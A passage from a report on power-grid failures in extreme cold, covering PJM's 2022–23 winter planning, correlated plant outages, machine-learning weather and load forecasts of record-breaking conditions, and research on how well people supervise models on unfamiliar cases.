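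Software can be a common cause of failure, just as weather can. In South Australia, eight wind farms had a similar software limit, but AEMO treated them as separate risks. Spreading the farms over a wider area would not have removed that limit.

### PJM's plan for the winter of 2022–23

PJM's winter plan allowed for several problems at once, so it is a good test of how much caution would have been enough. Bickel (2022), in *Operations Assessment Task Force 2022-23 Winter Study*, put PJM's installed capacity at 186,124 MW and its ordinary outages at 16,510 MW. PJM also allowed 6.2 GW for the worst single failure affecting both gas and electricity, and 6.1 GW for a day without wind or solar power.

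186.1 − 16.5 − 6.2 − 6.1 = 157.3 GW

PJM subtracted its 90/10 load of 143,782 MW and exports of 4.2 GW from the exact figure of 157,314 MW, which left 9,318 MW. It could also call on 7.6 GW of load management, its main form of demand response, for a total cushion of almost 17 GW. FERC and NERC list the exports among the deductions already made to reach 157,314 MW, but the figures add up only if the exports are subtracted afterwards.

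Bickel reported "no reliability concerns" from further tests, including ones for a gas pipeline disruption and the extreme load forecast. But PJM ran several of these tests at its 50/50 load, so they did not show what a pipeline failure would do on an extremely cold day.

| MW | PJM's extreme case | 24 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load | 143,782 | 131,113 |
| Unavailable capacity | 28,810 | About 47,000 |
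| Part of it due to gas supply | Up to 6,200 | Just over 11,000 |
| Net exports | 4,214 | About −2,800 in the hour to 8 a.m. |
| Load management | 7,600 | About 2,400 |

Load was 12,700 MW lower than in PJM's extreme case and also below its 50/50 forecast of 136,867 MW. Unavailable capacity was about 18,200 MW higher than PJM had allowed for. We can compare the effects of these two differences by changing one at a time and recalculating the reserves, keeping exports at 4.2 GW and leaving out load management.

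| Reserves (GW) | Load of 24 December | Extreme load |
|---|---|---|
| Outages PJM allowed for | 22.0 | 9.3 |
| Outages of 24 December | 3.8 | −8.9 |

PJM's plan failed because of the outages. With the outages it had allowed for, PJM could have served even the extreme load comfortably. With the actual outages, it had only 3.8 GW left at a load below its ordinary winter forecast. Even that margin is probably too high, because PJM had listed almost 6 GW of planned and maintenance outages the evening before, and the 47,000 MW outage figure does not appear to include them. If load had also reached the extreme forecast, the load management PJM expected would not have covered the shortage, and only a third of that load management arrived.

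A later cold spell supports this conclusion. On 22 January 2025, PJM's load reached 143,700 MW (American Public Power Association, 2025), almost exactly the extreme load in the 2022–23 plan, and PJM served it without shedding load. The weather was less severe than during Elliott, so more of PJM's plants could run.

PJM's day-ahead plan also underestimated peak load by 9,400 MW. But if that had been the only error, PJM would still have had about 24,600 MW of its expected capacity to spare.

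### How correlation uses up a margin

An invented example shows why planners need to know whether errors occur together. Suppose a planner's errors in forecasting load and outages both average zero and follow normal distributions (bell curves), with standard deviations (typical error sizes) of 4 GW for load and 6 GW for outages. The planner holds 20 GW of reserves to cover the two errors combined.

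The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the errors move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in step. The standard deviation of the combined error is

√(4² + 6² + 2 × ρ × 4 × 6)

| Correlation | Standard deviation of combined error | Chance of a shortfall above 20 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 GW | 0.3%, or one day in 360 |
| 0.4 | 8.4 GW | 0.9%, or one day in 110 |
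| 0.8 | 9.5 GW | 1.8%, or one day in 56 |

At a correlation of 0.8, a shortfall is more than six times as likely as when the errors are independent. The planner would need about 26 GW of reserves instead of 20 to bring the risk back to 0.3 percent. More accurate average forecasts of load or outages would not show that the extra 6 GW are needed.

Real errors are harder to handle because their correlation probably changes with the weather. On a mild winter day, a broken boiler is mostly unrelated to an error in the load forecast, but in deep cold, one unexpected drop in temperature can both raise load and stop plants. A planner who calculated a single correlation from every day of the winter would get a low figure because mild days are common.

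The same link increases reserves when the weather is milder than expected, as it was during Fern. PJM then had lower demand and more available generation than it expected, the reverse of what happened during Elliott.

### Modelling plants that fail together

The simplest way to plan for breakdowns, which gives each plant a fixed forced outage rate and treats failures as independent, greatly underestimates the risk of many plants failing at once. Suppose PJM had 400 equal plants of 465 MW, each with an 8 percent chance of being out, close to the worst rate of the two winters before Elliott. On average, about 15,000 MW would be out, with a standard deviation of 2,500 MW. A loss of 46,000 MW would be 12 standard deviations above the average and would effectively never happen. Yet PJM lost 22 percent of its capacity in 2014 and 24 percent in 2022.

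In a temperature-dependent model, each plant's chance of failure rises as the weather gets colder. The plants then fail together, even if no plant directly affects another, because they share the same temperature. If the chance for each of the 400 imaginary plants rises to 24 percent in deep cold, about 44,600 MW will be out on average, and a loss like Elliott's is ordinary for such a day.

Researchers had developed this approach before the Texas crisis. In 2019, Murphy, Sowell and Apt published a model that captures correlated failures and estimates how they depend on temperature (cited in *Stochastic Capacity Accreditation*, 2026). In 2020, Murphy, Lavin and Apt published a paper on what temperature dependence implies for how much capacity a grid needs (cited in *Comparing Generator Unavailability Models with Empirical Distributions from Open Energy Datasets*, 2022).

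More recent work also models how long failures last. *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (2026) presents a three-stage model for gas plants in extreme winter weather. When a simulated plant fails or loses output, the model keeps it in that state for an estimated number of hours before checking it again. Planners can run the model inside the hourly simulations they already use to estimate shortages. The length of a failure matters because a grid can recover from a large loss more easily if the plants return before the next peak.

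The data for such models are poor. The outage records available for the 2026 study did not include plant locations or identifiers, so the researchers had to use temperature and demand for a whole state or zone. They could not match a failure to the plant's local weather, its fuel supply or how hard the plant was running. All of these models are also fitted to data from only a few severe freezes, so their estimates for deeper cold are extrapolations, like those of the load models.

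Making outage rates depend on temperature does not always change a planning decision. *A Framework for Balancing Power Grid Efficiency and Risk* (2024) compares fixed outage rates with temperature-dependent ones and finds no clear difference in one case study. The paper cautions that the experiment could not show the full effect. The result is weak evidence against using temperature-dependent rates, especially given the losses PJM suffered twice in nine years.

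Operators have adopted these ideas unevenly. In December 2022, PJM rated only some types of plant by how much they contribute when the grid is most likely to run short, a measure called effective load carrying capability (ELCC). PJM's *ELCC Report December 2022* (2022) included wind, solar, storage, hydro and landfill gas, but not ordinary gas or coal plants, which made up most of the capacity that failed that month. PJM later extended these ratings to gas, coal and nuclear plants.

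Seasonal outlooks now put more emphasis on shared constraints. In its outlook for the winter of 2026–27, NERC warns that pipeline and transmission limits could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England during extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

A large expected surplus can still be too small if many plants fail at once. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM expected 180,800 MW of operational capacity and a peak load of 145,700 MW for the winter of 2025–26, a surplus of 35,100 MW. Losses as large as those on 24 December 2022 would exceed that surplus. PJM said its expectation depended on continued efforts to improve plant performance in extreme cold, and fewer plants did fail during Fern.

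### When operators share the model's history

Operators are another safeguard, since they can notice that a forecast looks wrong and correct it. How much protection they add depends on a conditional probability:

chance that both fail = chance the model is wrong × chance the operator misses the error when the model is wrong

An operator might catch 90 percent of a model's errors over a year. If the remaining 10 percent all occur in unfamiliar storms, the operator's check adds no protection in those storms. This can easily happen when operators learned what is normal from the same years that forecasters used to fit the model.

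PJM is the clearest example. Its load models, its estimate of plant failures and its forecasters' correction for the holiday all drew on recent, milder winters. The holiday correction made the forecast for 24 December worse.

PJM's staff had some older experience, since PJM had changed its winter procedures after the 2014 polar vortex. Staff can therefore miss the same risks as a model by choosing the same years as evidence, even if some of them remember worse ones.

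This explanation only partly fits the cases in which operators doubted a forecast. PJM's operators expected load to be uncertain and more plants to fail on 24 December, but recent history was a poor guide to the size of either.

LG&E/KU and Santee Cooper, the two operators that used adders, both had to shed load even though their load forecasts were more accurate. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) notes that LG&E/KU had never before shed load in an energy emergency, and that its partners had withdrawn capacity from a reserve-sharing group. LG&E/KU had assumed forced outage rates of 3.66 percent for coal and 6.36 percent for gas. Its load adder gave it little protection against errors in its other assumptions.

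ERCOT's staff were a much better check that same month, when their new software subtracted the holiday effect twice. Experienced forecasters could tell the result was wrong even though they had never seen that exact storm. The fault came from the software, not the historical record, so their experience was independent of it.

In California, operators did not share the main error. CAISO had a better load forecast than the retailers, but its market software kept that forecast from having any effect. In South Australia, operators and models shared the error, because AEMO's models omitted the turbine limit and its staff did not know about it.

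Operators shared a model's blind spots in some situations but not others. They had a good chance of catching a mistake when they knew from experience what the correct forecast should look like. In record conditions, they often sensed which way the forecast was wrong but had no comparable case for judging by how much. They had almost no chance of catching the mistake when neither they nor the model had the necessary information.

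Cost may also explain why some corrections were too small. Operators who suspect a much larger problem may still hesitate to start expensive plants, and they can face complaints afterwards, as PJM did over its precautions during Fern. We can't tell from the inquiries how often this happened. PJM's mistaken reduction for 24 December is stronger evidence of a shared blind spot because PJM's recorded reasoning was about holidays rather than cost.

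PJM had a source of evidence that did not depend on past winters. It joins a call at 3:30 every morning in which grid operators, including TVA, compare expected loads and reserves. By the time of the call on 23 December, TVA's plants had been failing for more than two hours.

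## Machine-learning forecasts of record-breaking weather and demand

The load models behind PJM's errors in 2022 had only three years of data, while machine-learning weather models train on about forty years of weather from the whole planet. Researchers have tested whether this larger record helps the weather models forecast rare storms, and the results depend partly on how new the weather is and partly on how the researchers score the forecasts.

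A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move through it. A machine-learning model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state six or twelve hours later. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match past weather, usually taken from ERA5, a global reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own prediction as the next input.

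The physical equations apply to record heat as well as mild weather, but a neural network learns only from past weather. The patterns it finds may not hold in conditions outside that record, just as a line fitted to data from mild winters may not hold in a deep freeze.

### The withheld cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this problem on purpose. They trained FourCastNet, an early machine-learning weather model, on different versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, then tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

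| What they removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5 | Failed to predict the strengthening |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the ocean they had removed |

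They trained five copies of each version, 25 in all, and ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting conditions. That gave 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

The stronger a cyclone is, the lower the air pressure at its centre. The researchers trained one version of the model without any samples in which tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), and counted a storm as Category 5 below 970 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full version fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa, which indicated only a moderate hurricane. When the researchers started that version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

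Ordinary checks would not have caught this, because the version trained without strong cyclones scored about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest ones.

Training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped the model forecast them in another. A version trained without the Western Pacific's strong storms did about as well as the full version on three of 13 storms there. But training on winter storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were just as low. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones run on heat from condensing moisture. The model needed examples of storms with the same mechanism, not just the same pressure. If load models behave similarly, data from a freeze in another region could help them forecast demand, provided homes there are heated in much the same way.

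The researchers tested one model, chosen partly because it took little compute to retrain, on one kind of weather. They expect the result to apply to newer models but did not test any. The experiment is still the cleanest evidence available because they knew exactly what was missing from the training data.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring records, counting one whenever temperature or wind at a point on land went beyond its most extreme value for that month in 1979 to 2017. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. These came from far fewer separate weather events, since one heat wave breaks records at many neighbouring points.

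One study compared three machine-learning models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, known as HRES. Over all days, the machine-learning models were mostly more accurate. In the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, with the widest gap in the first few days. The machine-learning forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The results for 2018 were similar.

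The machine-learning models also tended to miss the same records, which Zhang and colleagues think may be because the models share training data. Checking one model against another therefore offers limited protection, as with PJM's blended load forecasts.

### What a single forecast represents

Two replies in October 2026 argued that this comparison was unfair. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast, and their training favors predicting the average of all plausible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one plausible outcome.

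Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, and the record is 41°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 40°C. On days that break the record, the high averages 43°C, so the forecast is three degrees too low. On days above 43°C, it is four degrees too low. The error grows with the margin over the record, even though the forecast of the average is correct. Selecting cases by their outcome also favours a model that predicts extremes too often, because the sample excludes its false alarms.

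Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They also counted false alarms and compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had predicted a record, and HRES still did better. But they followed the usual practice of scoring HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather while scoring the main machine-learning models against ERA5. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2020, scoring all the models against the same reference each time. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three machine-learning models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES did better when the reference was the ECMWF analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

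A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent a range of possible outcomes. The share of forecasts above a threshold gives the probability of exceeding it. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two machine-learning ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble for heat over land in 2022. The Brier score in the table is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened.

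| | ECMWF | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| The same, measured at weather stations | 62–63% | 50–52% | 50–52% |
| Improvement on ECMWF's Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 24% | 21% |

The station results matter most here because, against ERA5, the machine-learning ensembles did better at some hours and worse at others. Even the better ensembles had no forecast high enough for about half of the station records, partly because a forecast for a whole grid square smooths out local peaks. A simple statistical correction of ECMWF's ensemble cut its misses to 9–16 percent against the ECMWF analysis, as few as the machine-learning models had, but improved the Brier score by only 14 percent.

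The study covered one year and only heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues included cold, which matters more for most of the grid crises described so far. Four machine-learning ensembles improved on ECMWF's score for cold records by 34 to 41 percent two days ahead and by 9 to 17 percent ten days ahead. The results for wind were mixed, and one small model did worse than ECMWF throughout.

Evidence is limited for records broken by a wide margin. In 2022, only 28 heat cases exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. At that threshold, WeatherNext 2 scored 61 percent better than ECMWF two days ahead because it gave fewer false alarms, but its forecasts for the 28 cases themselves were 18 percent worse. For cold, which had 203 such cases, all four models did better on the records that actually occurred.

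Newer models still have trouble predicting cyclone strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate the storms' peak winds, and ECMWF's forecasts of those winds were closer.

### New to a place or new to the world

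The replies refute, at least for temperature, the general claim that machine-learning models fail whenever weather breaks a record. A record high in London might be an ordinary July day in Madrid, so a network trained on the whole world may have plenty of similar examples in its training data. The replies do not refute the cyclone experiment, because Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones everywhere from the training data. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits on forecasting conditions outside the training data.

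Individual events fit this explanation only loosely. Zhang and colleagues cite GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai, which may have resembled past storms elsewhere. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) reports that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had much smaller errors than HRES for the February 2021 Texas winter storm. But in a presentation, Zhang and colleagues note that machine-learning models did worse than HRES in the Pacific Northwest heat wave a few months later.

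A warming climate makes training data out of date even when no record is broken. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that machine-learning models predict temperatures too low for today's climate, because their training data centre on a period 25 to 30 years earlier. In FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, the error appeared almost only in the hottest predictions. On a grid with a lot of air conditioning, this error would make the load forecast too low on the days of highest demand.

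Hybrid models keep some physical equations and use a neural network for the rest. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) summarizes earlier tests of one such model, NeuralGCM, which reproduced several expected effects of warming the oceans by 1 or 2°C but departed from physical expectations at 4°C. The equations seem to have extended the range of warming the model can simulate, but that range is still limited.

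### From degrees to megawatts

Grid operators need the temperature forecast mainly as an input to the load forecast. For small errors,

load error ≈ temperature error × MW per degree + the load model's own error

The number of megawatts per degree is not constant. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, use a curve fitted to ERCOT's load and Texas temperatures. Below 18.5°C, with T in degrees Celsius, it is

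load in MW = 47.2 T² − 1,560.6 T + 51,230

The table applies the curve to a forecast that is three degrees too warm.

| Forecast | Actual temperature | Load above forecast (MW) | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 7°C | 2,270 | 5% |
| 0°C | −3°C | 5,110 | 9% |
| −10°C | −13°C | 7,940 | 10% |

These figures are rough because the curve ignores the hour of the day and has few observations at its coldest end. But the same weather error throws off the demand forecast by more than three times as many megawatts in deep cold as on a cool day. If weather models also make larger errors in record cold, the two effects multiply.

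Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, tested how machine-learning load models respond to inaccurate weather inputs by adding random noise to the inputs of day-ahead forecasts for New England, California and an unnamed North American utility. The table gives the utility's results, because temperature was its only weather input. The researchers adjusted Chronos-2, a general forecasting model pre-trained on many kinds of data, to each grid. They trained TimesNet only on the grid's own data.

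| Temperature forecast supplied | Chronos-2, MAPE | TimesNet, MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.69% | 3.14% |
| Perfect | 1.99% | 2.24% |
| With noise as large as a simple statistical forecast's errors | 2.58% | 2.47% |
| With five times that noise | 5.62% | 5.33% |

Chronos-2 was the more accurate model when the weather forecasts were perfect, but it lost that lead as the forecasts got worse. With the noisiest forecasts, both models did much worse than they had with no temperature forecast, because they kept relying on misleading input.

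Real weather errors may do more harm than this noise. The researchers drew a separate random error for each hour, so overestimates partly offset underestimates. But when a cold front arrives early, the forecast can be too warm for many hours in a row. The results are also averages over a year, so they do not show how either model performs in a severe storm.

### When customers change their behaviour

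The lockdowns of 2020 changed people's habits overnight without changing the weather. EDF, France's main electricity provider, forecast load with a model that adds up separate effects for temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent load. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, report that such models usually had a mean absolute percentage error of about 1 percent. In the first few weeks of lockdown it was around 5 percent, and experts had to correct the forecasts. Weekday demand had begun to resemble Saturday demand, but the model still applied the effects for ordinary working days.

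The researchers, who worked at EDF, recovered most of the lost accuracy with recent data. One of their methods, a Kalman filter, multiplies each effect by a factor and updates the factors after every observation:

new factor = old factor + gain × latest forecast error

The gain sets how quickly the factors change. Suppose a lockdown cuts load to 85 percent of normal and the filter removes half of the remaining error each day. A single factor that starts at 1.00 falls to 0.925 after one day, 0.89 after two and 0.87 after three. By the fourth day, the forecast is about 2 percent too high. A higher gain would correct the error faster, but it would also make the model follow random changes in load on normal days. The researchers avoided some of this trade-off by specifying the lockdown's start date, so that the filter gave new data much more weight from then on.

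Adding data from Italy, where lockdown had started a week earlier, gave satisfactory forecasts from the first day of the French lockdown. Blending several models improved the results further, and accuracy came close to its pre-pandemic level. But the tests used actual temperatures instead of forecast temperatures, so they leave out one source of error that EDF would have faced.

This approach suits a change that lasts for weeks. In a two-day freeze, the filter in the example would still be catching up when load peaked. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to continual updating in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, because extreme events provide too few observations, too late. Early data can also mislead, as it did on 23 December 2022, when PJM's staff lowered the next day's forecast because of a slow morning.

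Hu and colleagues instead built a model that gives more weight to past periods that more closely resemble the forecast conditions. In extreme periods, its mean squared error was 22 percent lower than that of the best alternative, which means its typical error was about 12 percent smaller. The model resembles the similar-day method that grid operators already use and, like that method, depends on having a similar day in the data.

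### Adding physics or invented storms

Abubakkar and colleagues tried to build knowledge of heating and cooling into the model. During training, they penalised forecasts that strayed too far from the Texas temperature curve or changed too quickly from hour to hour. They also blended two kinds of neural network. The constraints lowered typical errors by 14.7 percent. In hours with unusual load in 2024 and 2025, the blend's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 21 percent lower than one network's alone and 41 percent lower than the other's.

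These results are weaker evidence about unprecedented storms than they appear. The model predicts load only one hour ahead, using the previous hour's load, but operators have to commit plants a day or more ahead. Its training data also included February 2021, when load shedding lowered metered load, so a model trained on uncorrected data would greatly underestimate demand in the deepest cold.

The constraints also come from past data. The limit on hourly changes is about 4,800 MW, which the training data exceeded in only one hour out of 200. In a storm, load could physically rise faster than that, but the training would have discouraged the model from predicting it.

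Another approach is to create the extremes that training data lack. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm had a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data. Sun and colleagues consider physical models a more promising source of these storms than generative AI, which nobody had shown could produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data.

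A simulated freeze supplies temperatures and winds but not electricity demand, which a load model also needs for training. Forecasters would have to calculate that demand from what they know about buildings, heat pumps and people's habits, and any mistakes would end up in the training data.

### Machine learning in the control room

People still make most of the decisions at grid operators that have described their use of machine learning. PJM's neural networks contributed to a load forecast that staff could change before publishing, as they did during Winter Storm Elliott. EDF's experts also overrode their model's forecasts in spring 2020.

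MISO's reserve model has a more direct effect because its uncertainty labels change the 30-minute reserve requirement as well as informing staff. A wrong label can therefore alter how much reserve MISO holds, even though people still decide which plants to start.

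## How well people supervise models on unfamiliar cases

Grid operators keep people in charge of forecasts partly so that someone can step in when a model goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people may be poorly prepared to do this. Engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which tend to be rare and difficult. Automation also takes over the routine work that would have kept people in practice.

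### What operators lose when a machine does the work

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an operator monitors an automatic system and takes over if it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new output level smoothly with a few actions. After a long spell of monitoring, the same person may overcorrect and make the output swing around its target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

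Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. In manually run plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what was happening. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then ask people to check those decisions. Operators cannot redo the calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. In a record storm, they may not have the experience to make that judgment.

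This account fits load shedding well, since TVA had never done it before December 2022 and ERCOT had cancelled its drills in the winter of its 2021 crisis. It fits load forecasting less well, because PJM's forecasters stayed in practice by routinely reviewing and changing their models' output. However, they had had little recent practice with severe cold.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the control reaches its limit, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Texas came close to this kind of hidden failure in 2021, when turbine governors held up the grid's frequency until they had little spare capacity left.

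Technology has become faster and more reliable since 1983, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews three fields and finds that the same problems remain. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures. Engineers often treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, but few procedures or automatic systems would work without people adapting to circumstances. ERCOT's forecasters adapted in December 2022 by switching from their faulty new models to cruder ones.

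### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it does not flag. Complacency is a failure to check a system closely enough, usually because it has worked well before. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Control rooms meet these conditions in a storm, when the same staff may be tracking plant failures, exports and demand response.

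People can also reject good advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes earlier experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had seen that humans made more. Professionals can also do worse by rejecting a model's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. These were everyday cases, though, and supervisors who don't improve on a model in such cases might still do so in unusual ones.

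*Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that giving people information about a machine-learning system's training data, design and performance made them follow its recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. People with different levels of technical knowledge followed wrong recommendations even on tasks they would otherwise have done correctly. By contrast, lecture slides from NASA present transparency as a way to reduce the problems caused by failed automation without giving up the benefits of working automation. According to the slides, both the problems and the benefits grow as more is automated.

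Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. Agreement is a poor test if the operator and the model both learned from the same mild winters. Forecasters get feedback every day, but almost none of it comes from conditions like those of a record storm.

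### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Most experiments on human supervision draw their test cases from the same data as the model's training cases. Two papers in 2021 studied distribution shift, where the test cases differ from the training data. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied people's reliance on models under covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used three prediction tasks and recruited 1,296 online workers for each task.

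In two tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained simple models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, then tested people and models on both older and younger defendants. In the third task, participants read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The researchers trained the model for this task only on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar to it.

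The table shows how accurate people and models were when working separately.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The models lost between 7 and 14 percentage points on unfamiliar cases. People lost about 5 points on the two tasks about defendants and gained about 5 on the biographies. This supports the idea that people cope better than models when conditions change, but people still weren't good supervisors. With the model's help, they did worse than the model alone on familiar cases, and on unfamiliar cases they never beat it by a statistically significant margin.

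Liu and colleagues also counted how often people gave the same answer as the model when the model was wrong. In pretrial release decisions, this happened less often with unfamiliar defendants, which the researchers take as a sign that people can recognise a model's mistakes. But the same difference appeared among participants who never saw the model's predictions and so could not have been recognising its mistakes. For unfamiliar defendants, participants who saw the predictions were more likely to repeat the model's errors than those who worked without help.

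Some participants could also change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. More of them found the help useful in the tasks about defendants, but the interactive tools did not make them more accurate or less likely to accept wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, people with these tools more often named age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less often named prior convictions, which predicted the outcome better.

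### Adjustments that are too similar

An operator correcting a load forecast has to decide how many megawatts to add, rather than choose between two answers. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested a task closer to this, in which participants adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. Some cases resembled the AI's training data and others were outliers. The best adjustments were larger for outliers, but participants' adjustments were too similar across the two kinds of case.

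Suppose a model is 2 units too low on familiar cases and 10 units too low on outliers. Someone who adds 6 every time will be 4 too high on the familiar cases and 4 too low on the outliers. In the experiment, participants who saw both kinds of case were about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far from the best prediction as those who saw only familiar cases or only outliers.

The researchers then tested labels that told people whether a case was familiar. A warning that a case's inputs lay outside the usual range brought people 35 percent closer to the best prediction on average. A label confirming that a case was familiar brought them 28 percent closer, and using both brought them 49 percent closer. The labels also worked for cases only slightly outside the training range.

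These are large effects from a simple measure, but it would probably have helped less in the grid crises. A check on inputs could have flagged the temperatures forecast for Winter Storm Elliott, but PJM's and Duke's staff already knew the weather was unusual. In South Australia, the check would have had to include the number of voltage dips, and nobody at AEMO knew that number mattered.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes a similar habit in people who know something the algorithm does not. They combine their own estimate with the algorithm's using a constant weight:

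final forecast = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

The weight *w* that people give their own judgment should rise when they have useful information the model lacks, but it tends to stay the same. The warning from Duke's meteorologists before Winter Storm Elliott was such information. To use it well, forecasters would have had to rely on the models much less than on a normal day.

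Software could instead combine the operator's and the model's estimates, but weights that suit ordinary winter days may fail in a storm. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a formula for combining human and AI forecasts on some topics, then tested it on a topic left out of the fitting. On some topics the formula did about as well as one fitted to that topic, or better, but results varied. The paper concludes that the relationship between human and AI judgments can shift in ways that are hard to anticipate.

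### When the advice suddenly gets worse

Newer research has measured how people cope when an adviser they have learned to trust becomes unreliable. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalysed five experiments with 1,074 participants. In one experiment, people made 30 chess decisions, choosing a move before and after seeing the AI's advice. For one group, the AI was right 80 percent of the time in the first 20 decisions and 20 percent in the last 10.

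That group's final choices were correct 70 percent of the time in the ten decisions before the change, 21 percent in the next five and 33 percent in the last five. The choices they made before seeing the AI's advice had no comparable drop in accuracy, so most of the loss came from following the advice. Of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough to compare, about four got back to 90 percent of their previous performance.

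An adviser that is wrong four times out of five is a harsher test than a load forecast that is seven percent too low. The recovery is still informative, because people had begun to adapt within ten decisions but were far from fully adapted, and a grid operator in a two-day freeze may have only a few peaks to learn from.

Two of the other experiments used nearly the same design. In one, 244 non-experts judged art, and in the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged cases in their own field. In both, the AI gave wrong advice on five of 24 cases.

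| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after seeing it | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Correct first answers kept despite wrong advice | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong first answers fixed after correct advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |

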